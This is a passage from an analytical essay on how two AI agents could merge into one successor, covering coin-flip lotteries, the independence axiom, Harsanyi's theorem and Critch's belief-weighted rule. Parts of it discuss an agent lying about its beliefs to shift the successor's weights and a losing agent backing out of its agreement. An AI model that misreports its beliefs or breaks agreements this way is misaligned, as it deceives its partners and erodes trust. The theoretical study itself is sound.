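Critch uses a cake example mainly to study disagreements about probability. In it, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. An even split gives them 20 each, while a coin toss for the whole cake gives them an expected 15 each. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds of the total, a robot that maximises the weighted sum cuts the cake in half, so no lottery is needed.

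If half the cake were worth only 10 to each of them, the coin flip would be better, and they would be in the same position as the AIs with an even split worth 0.4. Thresholds can make a lottery better than a split, as can economies of scale and projects that are useless until they are complete. But if the two AIs in Dai's example each wanted 50% of the universe instead of 60%, an even split could satisfy them both despite the threshold.

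Many separate decisions can also replace a lottery. Suppose each AI's goal is to win as many galaxies as possible, and an AI wins a galaxy if at least 60% of it becomes that AI's favourite item. There are 100 galaxies, and the chances in each are the same as before. The successor can devote 50 galaxies to each goal, so the paperclip AI wins 45 on average and the staple AI wins 42.5. A single coin toss for all 100 galaxies gives the same averages, but it leaves one AI with nothing.

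If the galaxies are all alike, the AIs still need to tell the successor how to divide them, because the weights either give all 100 to one goal or leave the successor indifferent between divisions. Real galaxies would differ in how well they suit paperclips. The successor then assigns each galaxy to the goal with the higher weighted score there, and as the weight on paperclips rises, galaxies switch from staples to paperclips. If no two switch at the same weights, the AIs can get within one galaxy of any efficient division without a coin flip.

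This works because each AI's utility adds up across galaxies. It would not work in Dai's original example, where only the total share counts.

Uncertainty about the world can also replace the coin flip. Dai assumed that the AIs know each goal's chance of success before they merge. Suppose instead that they know one goal has a 0.9 chance and the other 0.85, but think either goal is equally likely to be the easier one, and that the successor will find out which is easier before it has to choose. With equal weights, the successor pursues the easier goal. Each AI has a 50% chance that this is its own goal, so each has an expected utility of 0.45. A fair coin would give each of them only 0.4375, because it would sometimes select the harder goal.

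## Is agreeing to a coin flip consistent with expected-utility theory?

A lottery's expected utility is an average of the utilities of its outcomes, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore prefer a lottery to some of its outcomes, but never to all of them. Yet the paperclip and staple AIs may both reject any merger that does not include a coin flip. If their successor shared this attitude, it would prefer the coin flip to making paperclips and also to making staples, which violates the independence axiom.

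Economists were arguing about this problem decades before anyone applied it to AI.

### Diamond's objection

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a small example against Harsanyi's theorem. Two people, A and B, have equal claims to something that they cannot divide. Each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the choice roughly like this:

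| Policy | Utilities if heads | Utilities if tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the good to A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Toss a fair coin for it | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

With equal weights, the total is 1 whoever gets the good, so giving it to A and tossing a coin both score 1. Diamond thought society should prefer the toss because it gives B a "fair shake", and he concluded that society's preferences should not have to obey expected-utility theory. Unequal weights do not make the toss the better policy either. If A's weight is 1.1 and B's is 1, giving the good to A scores 1.1 and the toss scores 1.05.

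Diamond's judgement also conflicts with State Dominance, a much weaker principle than independence. State Dominance implies that two policies are equally good if their results are equally good however the world turns out. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use it to discuss a version of the case with one kidney and two patients, A and B. One policy gives A the kidney regardless, and the other gives it to A if a coin lands heads and to B if it lands tails. The results are the same on heads and equally good on tails, so the policies must be equally good. Rank-dependent utility, a rival to expected utility that can give extra weight to bad outcomes, also satisfies State Dominance. A successor that used it to rank lotteries for the whole group would therefore still rank the toss no higher than giving A the kidney outright.

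Fairness also may not always favour a coin flip. In an example that Mongin and Pivato take from Adler and Sanchirico, one policy gives A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 1 whatever happens. Under the other policy, a coin flip decides which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The coin flip gives each an expected utility of 2, but the final result is always more unequal than under the first policy.

Merging AIs can avoid this dispute because neither has to care about fairness to agree to a coin flip. If each system could get 1.5 on its own, B would refuse the first policy and both would accept the second. A agrees to the coin flip because B would refuse anything better for A.

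### Harsanyi's replies

In 1975, Harsanyi replied to Diamond that anyone judging on behalf of society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, including the axioms of expected utility. Amartya Sen objected that this begs the question, since the dispute is about what those standards are. The economist Mark Machina later described a mother who has one present and two children and would rather draw lots than give it to either child directly. Her preference violates expected-utility theory, but Machina thought it rational.

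One defence of the axiom is that the mother's preference for the toss is too weak to matter. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong post, discusses a version by a writer called Academian, in which calling a parent "indifferent" between the toss and a direct gift means only that the parent would not give up any chance of something important to have the toss. The post objects that this defence works only when the violation of independence is negligible. In a merger the toss is far from negligible, since it raises B's expected utility from 0 to 0.5.

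Harsanyi's deeper reply was that by the time society has to choose between A and B, a "great lottery of life" has already decided who has which talents, needs and opportunities. He asked why a lottery run by officials would be any fairer. Few people, for instance, would think it an improvement to redistribute everyone's genes at random.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, agree that a second lottery over genes adds nothing, because people no longer have equal claims to the best genes once nature has held the first, but they argue that this does not make the first lottery worthless. They also point out, following Sen, that a utilitarian should be indifferent to reshuffling the genes, which seems wrong too.

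The lottery of life matters even less to merging AIs. An AI built to make staples gains nothing from the fact that its designers might have built it to make paperclips instead. It judges the deal by its actual goal, so a successor that makes only paperclips is worthless to it.

### A successor that remembers the toss

Epstein and Segal also worked out what a group's preferences could look like if they favoured Diamond's toss. Individuals still maximise expected utility, and the group still satisfies strong Pareto and continuity. In place of independence, Epstein and Segal impose two conditions on pairs of lotteries that the group finds equally good:

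- *Randomisation preference*: if one member prefers the first lottery and another prefers the second, the group prefers a fair coin flip between them to either one.
- *Mixture symmetry*: swapping the odds makes no difference, so a mixture with odds of one third to two thirds is as good as one with odds of two thirds to one third.

They prove that the group must then maximise a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities, which can include squares of those utilities and products of two members' utilities. The function must increase with each member's utility, and the midpoint of two equally good utility vectors must score higher than either.

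The product of two positive expected utilities is a function of this kind. If we add 1 to every utility in Diamond's example to keep the numbers positive, giving the good to either person scores 2 × 1 = 2, and the toss scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. This successor respects unanimous preferences over lotteries because it multiplies expected utilities. The product successor in the earlier proof did not respect them, because it multiplied the utilities of each outcome before averaging.

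A successor like this might never stop tossing. If the coin picks A and the successor considers the problem afresh, it again compares 2 with 2.25 and tosses again. Epstein and Segal avoid this by having the successor take into account what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. Giving A the good then completes a fair toss, which scores 2.25. A second toss would leave A with an overall chance of one quarter and B with three quarters, which scores 1.25 × 1.75, or about 2.19, so the successor stops after one toss.

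Forgetting the toss can also lead a successor to abandon the best plan. In another of their examples, two people share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. A person's first unit of money is worth 2 and the second is worth 1. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so the winner gets 12 and the loser gets 2. After the toss, a successor that compares products of the two payoffs but has forgotten the toss would give all the money to the loser, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. If it instead averages each person's payoff over both possible outcomes of the toss, the plan scores 7 × 7 = 49 and giving the loser all the money scores 6 × 7.5 = 45, so it keeps to the plan.

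The drawback is that two successors with identical options can act differently because of things that might have happened but didn't. It is also unclear how far back they should look. If A was lucky in an earlier gamble, whether B should be compensated now depends on the starting point, which Epstein and Segal leave open.

### Does anyone actually prefer the toss?

Dai concluded from his 2008 example of the paperclip and staple AIs that we should not expect AIs to obey standard decision theory, and that we need a broader definition of rationality. He suggested that the standard theory was designed for individuals, whereas an AI may have to represent a group, because it results from a merger or because its designers built it to serve a whole society.

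A reader who later came across his example on LessWrong proposed a simpler solution, tossing a trusted coin and then building a successor with the winner's goal.

No agent in this procedure violates expected-utility theory. The paperclip AI would most like a successor that makes paperclips for certain, and the staple AI would most like one that makes staples, so neither prefers the coin flip to both of its outcomes. Each accepts the flip because the other would veto its favourite outcome and the flip is better than no deal. After the toss, the successor has a single utility function and maximises it. The pair seems to prefer the lottery to each of its outcomes only if we treat the pair as one agent, which expected-utility theory does not require.

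This seems to answer Dai's example, but only if the successor gets its goal after the toss. Suppose the AIs build the successor first and leave the toss to it. If they choose weights that make the two goals score the same, the successor is willing to toss a coin but has no reason to. If tossing uses any resources, it will pick a goal without tossing. To make it toss reliably, they have to give it either preferences that violate independence or a goal that refers to the coin.

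### Garrabrant's case against independence

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of decision theory, thinks a group can reasonably have preferences that violate independence. His example is a married couple, whom he treats as a single agent. Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob cares more, so if these were the only options they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would much prefer to either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Bob already benefits from the 80% chance of California, so they think it fair for Alice to get her way if the job falls through.

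Garrabrant gives no numbers, but the following utilities fit the story if the couple maximises the product of their expected utilities:

| City | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Boston | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| California | 4 | 10 | 40 |

Without California, Boston easily beats Atlanta. With an 80% chance of California, using Atlanta as the fallback gives Alice 4.4 and Bob 8.2, for a product of about 36.1, while using Boston gives them 4 and 8.8, for a product of 35.2. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options therefore reverses the couple's preference, which violates the independence axiom.

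The usual objection is that someone could exploit them. After the job falls through, a stranger offers to let them move to Boston instead if they pay a penny. If they looked only at the two remaining cities, they would pay it to abandon their own plan. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse because they are "updateless", meaning they keep to the policy they chose before they learned about the job.

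*On The Independence Axiom* puts this in general terms, using a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that independence follows from two assumptions about decisions made in stages: the agent carries out its plans, and at each stage it considers only what is still possible. An agent that doesn't satisfy the second assumption can violate independence without being exploited, as long as it sticks to its plans. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*.

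The post originally said that an agent could also protect itself by predicting its own later choices and planning around them. After Elliott Thornley corrected this, the post now says that such an agent may still pay for something it could have kept for free. Thornley also complained that the post does not address the arguments against resolute choice. Those arguments matter here because a resolute agent must sometimes act against what it would prefer if it considered only its remaining options.

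Even if independence is not needed to avoid exploitation, Alice and Bob don't have to give it up. Suppose they maximise a weighted sum in which Alice's weight is twice Bob's. California then scores 18, Atlanta 13 and Boston 12. They move to California if they can and to Atlanta if they can't, as in Garrabrant's story. They also refuse the stranger's offer, because these weights make them prefer Atlanta.

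The reversal appears only when we compare this couple with one that never had a chance of California and so settled on different weights. Garrabrant's example therefore describes how two parties bargain better than it describes how their successor should behave. If the successor keeps the weights set by the bargain, it follows the plan and satisfies independence.

In a December 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*, Garrabrant wrote that every argument he knew for utility assumes that an agent, after making an observation, stops caring about the possible worlds where the observation came out differently. Alice and Bob can care about those worlds and still use a weighted sum. If they score whole plans, including the California branch, they will get the same fallback as if they had scored each branch separately.

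Garrabrant's view does differ in practice when there was no earlier bargain. If the couple had never discussed a fallback before losing the job, he thinks they might still follow the plan they would have made. An expected-utility maximiser in Bob's position would have no such reason to accept Atlanta. AIs that honour hypothetical agreements would also have to decide which one counts. This is the same difficulty as deciding how far back Epstein and Segal's successor should look.

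### Can we write the toss into the outcomes?

Another way to keep the axiom is to describe the outcomes in more detail. According to Bradley and Stefánsson, the philosopher John Broome and others argue that if a fair procedure matters, it should be part of the outcome. In the kidney case, "A gets the kidney after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "A gets the kidney without a toss". If we value the first at 1 and the second at 0.9, and do the same for B, the toss has an expected utility of 1 and a direct gift has 0.9, so an expected-utility maximiser prefers the toss.

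*On The Independence Axiom* objects that this makes the axiom unfalsifiable. Whenever someone seems to violate independence, we can add some difference in the circumstances to the description of the outcomes. The axiom is then consistent with whatever people choose, so it can't guide their choices.

Broome's reply also has a technical problem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require an agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including one that gives "A gets the kidney after a fair toss" with certainty. But if A is certain to get the kidney, there was no fair toss. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that the right description of outcomes matters but think Broome's reply leaves open how to describe them without contradiction. They prefer a theory in which an outcome's value can depend explicitly on the chances people had.

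When AIs merge, the Pareto condition also restricts what the successor can value. The paperclip AI cares how many paperclips there are, not how the successor decided to make them, and the staple AI cares about staples in the same way. Both are therefore indifferent between paperclips after a fair toss and the same number of paperclips without one. The Pareto condition then requires the successor to be indifferent too. It can value fairness only if at least one of its makers does, so Broome's reply cannot explain why two AIs that care nothing about fairness would need a coin.

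It is more useful to make the successor's goal depend on how the coin lands. For example, its utility could be 1 if the coin lands heads and it makes paperclips, or if the coin lands tails and it makes staples, and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary utility function. The successor looks at the coin and pursues the corresponding goal, so it doesn't need to value the toss itself.

This successor also violates shared indifference. With a fair coin, the original AIs would be indifferent to swapping the rule to make heads mean staples and tails mean paperclips. The successor gives the original rule a score of 1 and the swapped rule a score of 0. Both AIs would therefore accept a small bonus to swap the rule before the toss, but the successor would refuse it.

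But this conflict cannot arise after the toss. If the coin lands heads, the successor maximises a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on paperclips and 0 on staples, and if it lands tails the weights are reversed. Harsanyi's theorem therefore holds whichever way the coin lands. The AIs only have to agree on the rule before they build the successor.

This description also leaves the axiom with testable content, because the AIs choose the extra detail in advance and both can check it. Once the coin has landed heads, the successor must prefer paperclips to staples whatever else is mixed into the options. If it behaved otherwise, the AIs could not excuse it by inventing a new kind of outcome afterwards. The complaint about unfalsifiability applies when someone redescribes the outcomes to fit choices an agent has already made.

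### Ngo's cakes

In 2025 Richard Ngo objected more broadly to weighted sums. Alice and Bob each have a utility proportional to the amount of cake they get, so a weighted sum has the same problem here as in dividing a dollar. Ngo thought they might want a successor that values fairness between them, but a weighted sum cannot include this new value. They could toss a coin, but in his view they would then no longer act as an expected-utility maximiser, and the loser would have a strong incentive to back out.

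He is right that the successor cannot acquire a concern for fairness that neither Alice nor Bob has. His objection to the coin flip is less convincing. He argued that even a coin flip violates Harsanyi's theorem, because the theorem requires a weighted average of utilities, not a probability distribution over weighted averages. But the theorem is about how a given successor ranks lotteries, so it does not rule out choosing at random which successor to build.

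One reader replied that agents who value cake in proportion to its amount should not mind an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose the available resources can make 110 cakes for one agent or 100 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who could get 110. With equal weights, the successor gives all 110 cakes to that agent, so each expects 55. If it divided the resources equally, one would get 55 cakes and the other 50, so each would expect 52.5. Both would choose the first deal in advance, although it will leave one of them with nothing.

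Ngo accepted the point but thought the approach would fail as soon as the bargaining became slightly less ideal. For example, if Bob could secretly make himself a little cheaper to supply, he would get every cake. Alice would refuse the merger if she learned beforehand that she was more expensive to supply.

cousin_it's reply was that realistic agents have more complicated preferences than a love of cake, so their frontiers will usually be curved and they won't need a coin. A curved frontier also makes the successor less sensitive to small differences. On a frontier shaped like a quarter circle, raising Alice's weight by 1% changes an even division of about 0.707 each to 0.711 for Alice and 0.704 for Bob. With cakes, the same change gives Alice everything.

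How often this helps depends on what AIs want. The reader who defended all-or-nothing deals said they put most weight on values with linear returns. An AI with such values may care as much about the last galaxy as about the first. So cousin_it's reply may cover most mergers, but it doesn't remove the problem of the loser who backs out.

### Can the loser back out?

Suppose B loses the toss and would now do better by fighting than by keeping the deal. Backing out is then consistent with expected-utility theory, because B's preferences have not changed. Even before the toss, B would have liked a deal that let it fight after losing, but A would never have agreed to one. The problem is therefore enforcement, since an agent can obey all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and still break its promises. A resolute agent might honour the result, but A can rely on this only if it can verify that B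 is resolute.

The temptation disappears if both systems hand over their resources before the toss. They can also make the toss hard to rig. For example, each could lock in a secret 0 or 1, and the successor could pursue A's goal if the numbers match and B's if they differ. The toss is fair as long as at least one of them chooses its number at random.

But transferring everything to a successor requires a lot of trust in it. Tim Freeman's idea of joint construction could provide that trust, because A and B would both see the successor's code, including the toss and the rule for choosing a goal. A and B would then shut down, so neither could break the agreement after losing the toss.

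Ngo's objection about neural networks that nobody can interpret applies here too. A and B might agree that tails means staples, but B could not tell by inspecting the finished network whether it would make staples after tails. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so this is a serious limitation. Better methods for interpreting networks would reduce it, and joint control of the successor's training might too, but B would need strong evidence before giving up everything it had.

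Without that evidence, the two systems may prefer to keep some power. In his exchange with cousin_it, Ngo compared a merger to a marriage. It might be most efficient for one spouse to make all the decisions and take the other's wishes into account, but nothing would make that spouse keep considering those wishes after gaining complete power. Couples therefore usually share power, even if some of their decisions then conflict. Ngo expects agents that cannot verify a successor's goals to accept some inefficiency too, rather than depend on a promise they cannot enforce.

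## What happens when the merging agents disagree about probabilities?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the merging agents and their successor all calculate expected utility from the same probabilities, so they must agree on the odds of every lottery. A coin flip, for example, can settle a merger only because both systems expect the coin to land heads half the time. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out how restrictive it is to assume shared probabilities. Even people who all want peace may disagree about which policy will bring it.

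Economists describe such disagreements with a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Agents choose among *acts*. An act specifies an outcome for each way the world might turn out, but not how likely each way is. Each agent has its own probabilities, called its prior, and ranks acts by its expected utility under that prior.

Dai included an example of this kind in the 2008 message about paperclips and staples. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each try costs $1. Each AI values the safe's contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of the combination, but because their priors differ, they have different combinations in mind. On its own, each AI would try its guess and expect a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

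Suppose they merge into a successor whose prior is the average of theirs. It gives each guess a 45% chance of being right, so a try is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. That is less than 2, so the successor tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge. An unequal average doesn't help, because no average makes the successor try both guesses. If the first AI's beliefs count for 75% of the average, for example, the successor tries the first AI's guess, which is now worth 2.025, but not the second's.

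Yet the averaging successor, which both AIs reject, makes better use of the money whatever the combination is. At most one of the guesses can be right, so if each AI gets only what its own guess unlocks, two tries yield at most 3 in total. The same $2 spent elsewhere yields 4.

### Betting a cake on its colour

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) studied what a successor should do if its makers keep their different beliefs. They hoped to make joint control of a powerful AI attractive enough that rival nations would share one instead of racing to build their own. In their main example, Alice and Bob's robot has to divide the cake. Half is worth 20 to each person, and the whole is worth 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

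Suppose they tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own beliefs, and Bob expects the same by his. An even split would give them 20 each, so both prefer the bet.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities won't carry out this bet, because the colour it sees doesn't change how much either of them would enjoy the cake. As before, the robot cuts the cake in half if Alice's share of the total weight is between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to whoever has the larger weight. At exactly one third, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could let the colour decide, but Alice would still never get more than half. Whatever the weights are, either Alice or Bob, or both, expects 20 or less.

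### Weights that depend on what the successor observes

Critch had already found the general rule, which the paper with Russell restates. To be efficient by the agents' own lights, a successor must use each agent's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that agent. It must also multiply each agent's starting weight by the probability that the agent gave to what the successor has observed. If o stands for the observations so far, the successor chooses the action that maximises

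w_A P_A(o) E_A[u_A | o] + w_B P_B(o) E_B[u_B | o]

Here w_A is Alice's starting weight, P_A(o) is the probability she gave to the observations, and E_A[u_A | o] is the utility she would expect from the action after seeing them. Bob's terms are defined the same way.

The successor can randomise over whole policies, so the feasible set is convex even when Alice and Bob use different probabilities. By the supporting-line argument, every efficient policy maximises w_A E_A[u_A] + w_B E_B[u_B] for some non-negative weights, which we can scale to add up to 1.

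The sum in the previous paragraph is also a policy's expected score in an imaginary decision problem that starts with a hidden, weighted coin flip. The coin picks Alice with probability w_A and Bob with probability w_B. The world then works as the chosen agent believes it does, and the successor's score is that agent's utility. So an efficient policy for two agents who disagree is also the best policy for one ordinary agent who doesn't know how the coin landed.

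That agent can learn about the coin from what it observes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin picked Alice is now

w_A P_A(o) / (w_A P_A(o) + w_B P_B(o))

The agent weights Alice's utility by this probability and Bob's by the corresponding one. The two probabilities have the same denominator, so dropping it doesn't change the agent's choice and gives Critch's rule.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Scaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If the cake is green, the scores are reversed and Bob gets it all. The robot makes the same bet as long as Alice's starting weight is between about 0.18 and 0.82.

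A milder disagreement might change nothing. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, a red cake would shift the ratio only to 3 to 2. The robot would give Alice everything only if the ratio were above 2 to 1, so it would cut the cake in half. Alice and Bob would approve, because the bet would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each, less than the 20 each gets from half the cake.

Over many observations, though, small differences in probability compound. If Alice gives each of ten observations a 60% chance and Bob gives each a 50% chance, the ratio of her weight to Bob's grows by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. If they agree about all probabilities, the ratio never changes, and the successor maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell derive Harsanyi's formula as this special case.

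Merging agents can also use a disagreement in place of a coin toss. Suppose the paperclip AI is 60% sure that a future measurement will be high, and the staple AI is 60% sure that it will be low. If the successor makes paperclips after a high reading and staples after a low one, the paperclip AI expects 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the staple AI expects 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51. With a fair coin, they would expect only 0.45 and 0.425.

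Alice gets more cake if she is right about the cake's colour, which may seem odd. The imaginary coin determines both how the world works and whose utility counts, so the successor acts as if it could discover the correct values by looking at the world. Critch notes that many people would say this confuses "is" with "ought". He also speculates that something similar might explain why some people feel they can find objective answers to moral questions. The weights shift because both agents, before seeing the evidence, prefer a successor whose weights shift, so the rule doesn't require moral questions to have objective answers.

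### A test on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small successor of this kind. It moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake, with one goal square for each of the two people it serves. The first person believes every move goes where the successor intends, while the second believes each move has a 20% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square.

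The researchers computed a policy for the combined problem and first ran it in a world without slips. The successor set off towards the second person's goal, but after eight successful moves in a row, it turned and went to the first person's goal. The first person had given each success a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of the first person's weight to the second's by 1.25, and eight successes multiplied it by about 6.

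In a world with slips, the first move failed. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the successor headed for the second person's goal. No later observation could restore the weight. An AI that agrees to such a contract should therefore be very reluctant to give any possible observation a probability of exactly zero.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing person would expect at each step, since people who expect little from the successor may want to end the cooperation. At each step they ran 100 simulations in which the world worked as the loser believed. In the world without slips, the second person's expected reward stayed high until the successor turned, then fell sharply. In the other world, the first person's expected reward collapsed after one move.

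The successor's change of direction is not surprising, because the theorem requires the weights to shift. The losers' expectations are more informative, because they suggest that the temptation to back out can come suddenly, before the successor has reached either goal. Critch and Russell also say that the benefits of such a contract depend on the parties upholding it after it has settled their bets.

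### Sharing evidence before betting

Critch's theorem makes the strong assumption that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and know each other's current probabilities for an event, know that they know them, and so on, then those probabilities must be equal. So if Alice and Bob have this shared knowledge and still disagree, they must have started with different priors.

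Before reaching that point, each should treat the other's opinion as evidence. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives an example where averaging opinions produces a badly wrong answer. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. We then ask each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls (none or two) between them.

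Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10%, the average is also 10%. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. The two people would reach the same conclusion if they told each other their answers.

Merging AIs should pool their evidence before they negotiate over any remaining disagreement. Critch suggests that they might also have to bargain over the evidence, with one AI accepting a lower weight in the merged goal in return for information that only the other has.

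The agents may also lie about their beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob have settled on equal starting weights, and Alice falsely reports that she thinks red and green equally likely. If the cake is red, she still gets all of it, because her weight is five times Bob's. If it is green, her share of the weight is about 0.36 instead of 0.1, which is just enough for the robot to split the cake. By her true beliefs, she now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 instead of 27. Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18. Critch lists getting honest reports of beliefs among the problems he had not solved.

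### Why one set of beliefs is not enough

Economists knew long before Critch's paper that a group of agents with different beliefs cannot simply be given one set of beliefs and one set of values. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that derive the group's probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and its utilities only from their utilities. They proved that if the group must adopt any probabilities that all its members share and make efficient choices, it must always take its beliefs from one member.

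Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995, using Savage's framework. If the agents' preferences vary enough, a successor with its own probabilities and utilities cannot satisfy strong Pareto. Such a successor can satisfy strict unanimity, but only if one agent dictates the successor's probabilities or its utilities.

A version of the cake example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the robot has its own probability p that the cake is red. It can also hand out biscuits, and neither Alice nor Bob cares whether the other gets one. The robot must choose between two offers to Alice: a biscuit if the cake is red, or an 80% chance of a biscuit from a spinner that everyone trusts. Alice prefers the first offer because she is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is indifferent. Strong Pareto therefore requires the robot to prefer the first offer, so p must be above 80%.

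Now let the robot offer Bob a biscuit if the cake is green, or an 80% chance of one from the spinner. By the same reasoning, the robot must give green a probability above 80%, so p must be below 20%. No value of p meets both requirements.

If the robot only has to respect weak preferences that Alice and Bob share, it could give Bob's utility no weight and adopt Alice's probabilities, or do the reverse, but neither option is attractive. If it gave both utilities positive weight, it would have to match Alice's probabilities in decisions about her biscuits and Bob's in decisions about his. Critch's successor does this, which is possible only because it has no single set of beliefs.

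Vaguer beliefs help only to a limited extent. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues about agents that consider a range of probabilities plausible. Such an agent finds one option at least as good as another only if every probability in its range supports this. If Alice's range for red is 50% to 90% and Bob's is 10% to 60%, a successor can respect both by using probabilities between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap.

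Nakamura then allows agents to find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. Even if their ranges overlap, the successor now has to ignore someone unless there is a probability that all the agents consider most plausible. A slight difference between their best guesses is enough to cause this.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Many economists blame the Pareto condition for these results. Gilboa and colleagues illustrate their objection with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning. At exactly 85%, his expected utility is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so both prefer to fight. But their utilities will sum to −4 whoever wins.

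Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. The gentlemen want opposite outcomes and have opposite beliefs, and the two disagreements cancel out. In his own example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbour. Some look forward to the bridge sweeping away their old way of life. Others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argues that an organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should not count this agreement as a reason to do so. In his view, preferences alone are not reasons, and the reasons behind these preferences contradict each other.

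Alice and Bob's bet fits this description. Splitting the cake gives them a total utility of 40, and the bet gives them 30 whatever the colour, so someone with no opinion about the colour would see only a loss of 10. Each accepts the bet because each expects the other to bear that loss.

This seems a good reason for a government not to arrange such bets for its citizens. It is less relevant to a merger, because Alice and Bob can decide to build the robot without anyone else's approval, and each expects to do better with one that bets. Gilboa and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue only that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place.

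The objection still gives Alice a reason to hesitate and ask what Bob knows, since he is so eager to take the other side of her bet. But if she has already accounted for his evidence and is still 90% sure of red, she will want the bet, even though an outsider would consider it wasteful.

### Restoring the weighted sum

If we reject spurious unanimity, we can weaken the Pareto condition to exclude it. Gilboa and colleagues require the successor to share the agents' indifference between two acts only when the agents agree on the probability of every outcome under each act. They prove that a successor with its own probabilities and utilities satisfies this condition exactly when both are weighted sums of the agents'. The weights on probabilities add up to 1 and can differ from the weights on utilities. Ruling out negative weights requires stronger conditions.

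This result may be surprising, because their condition doesn't directly specify how to combine beliefs. The proof starts with an event to which every agent gives a 50% chance. Consider an act that yields one prize if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Swapping the prizes makes no difference to any agent, so it must make no difference to the successor. The successor must therefore also give the event a 50% chance. Gilboa and colleagues build on this step to show that the successor's probability for any event is a weighted sum of the agents' probabilities. They can use Harsanyi's theorem for utilities, because the agents agree on the probabilities of enough events to construct every lottery the theorem needs.

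*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) builds on this approach by averaging the agents' beliefs and adding their utilities after scaling each to run from 0 to 1.

With equal weights, such a successor gives red a 50% chance and cuts the cake in half. It is also the successor that tried neither combination of the safe in Dai's example. The weaker condition therefore restores the weighted sum, but the AIs in that example would still refuse to merge. Alice and Bob might accept the robot and then add a contract that changes its weights according to the colour of the cake, which would bring back Critch's rule.

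Averaging beliefs also conflicts with learning. Suppose Alice gives some hypothesis a 90% chance and Bob gives it 10%, and then they see evidence that both consider four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If we average first, the successor starts at 50% and moves to 80%. If Alice and Bob update first, they reach about 97% and 31%, and the average is only 64%. So the successor's opinion depends on whether it was built before or after the evidence arrived.

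*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) avoids this by taking a weighted sum of utilities but a geometric average of beliefs, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. In the example, Alice's odds on the hypothesis are 9 to 1 and Bob's are 1 to 9. Their geometric average is 1 to 1, which the evidence raises to 4 to 1. If they update before merging, their odds become 36 to 1 and 4 to 9, and the geometric average is again 4 to 1, so the successor reaches 80% either way.

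Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, question whether one theorem should settle both what the successor should believe, which is a question about evidence, and how it should weigh its makers' goals, which is a question of ethics. Their own Pareto condition applies only to events whose probabilities the agents almost agree on, however much their other beliefs differ.

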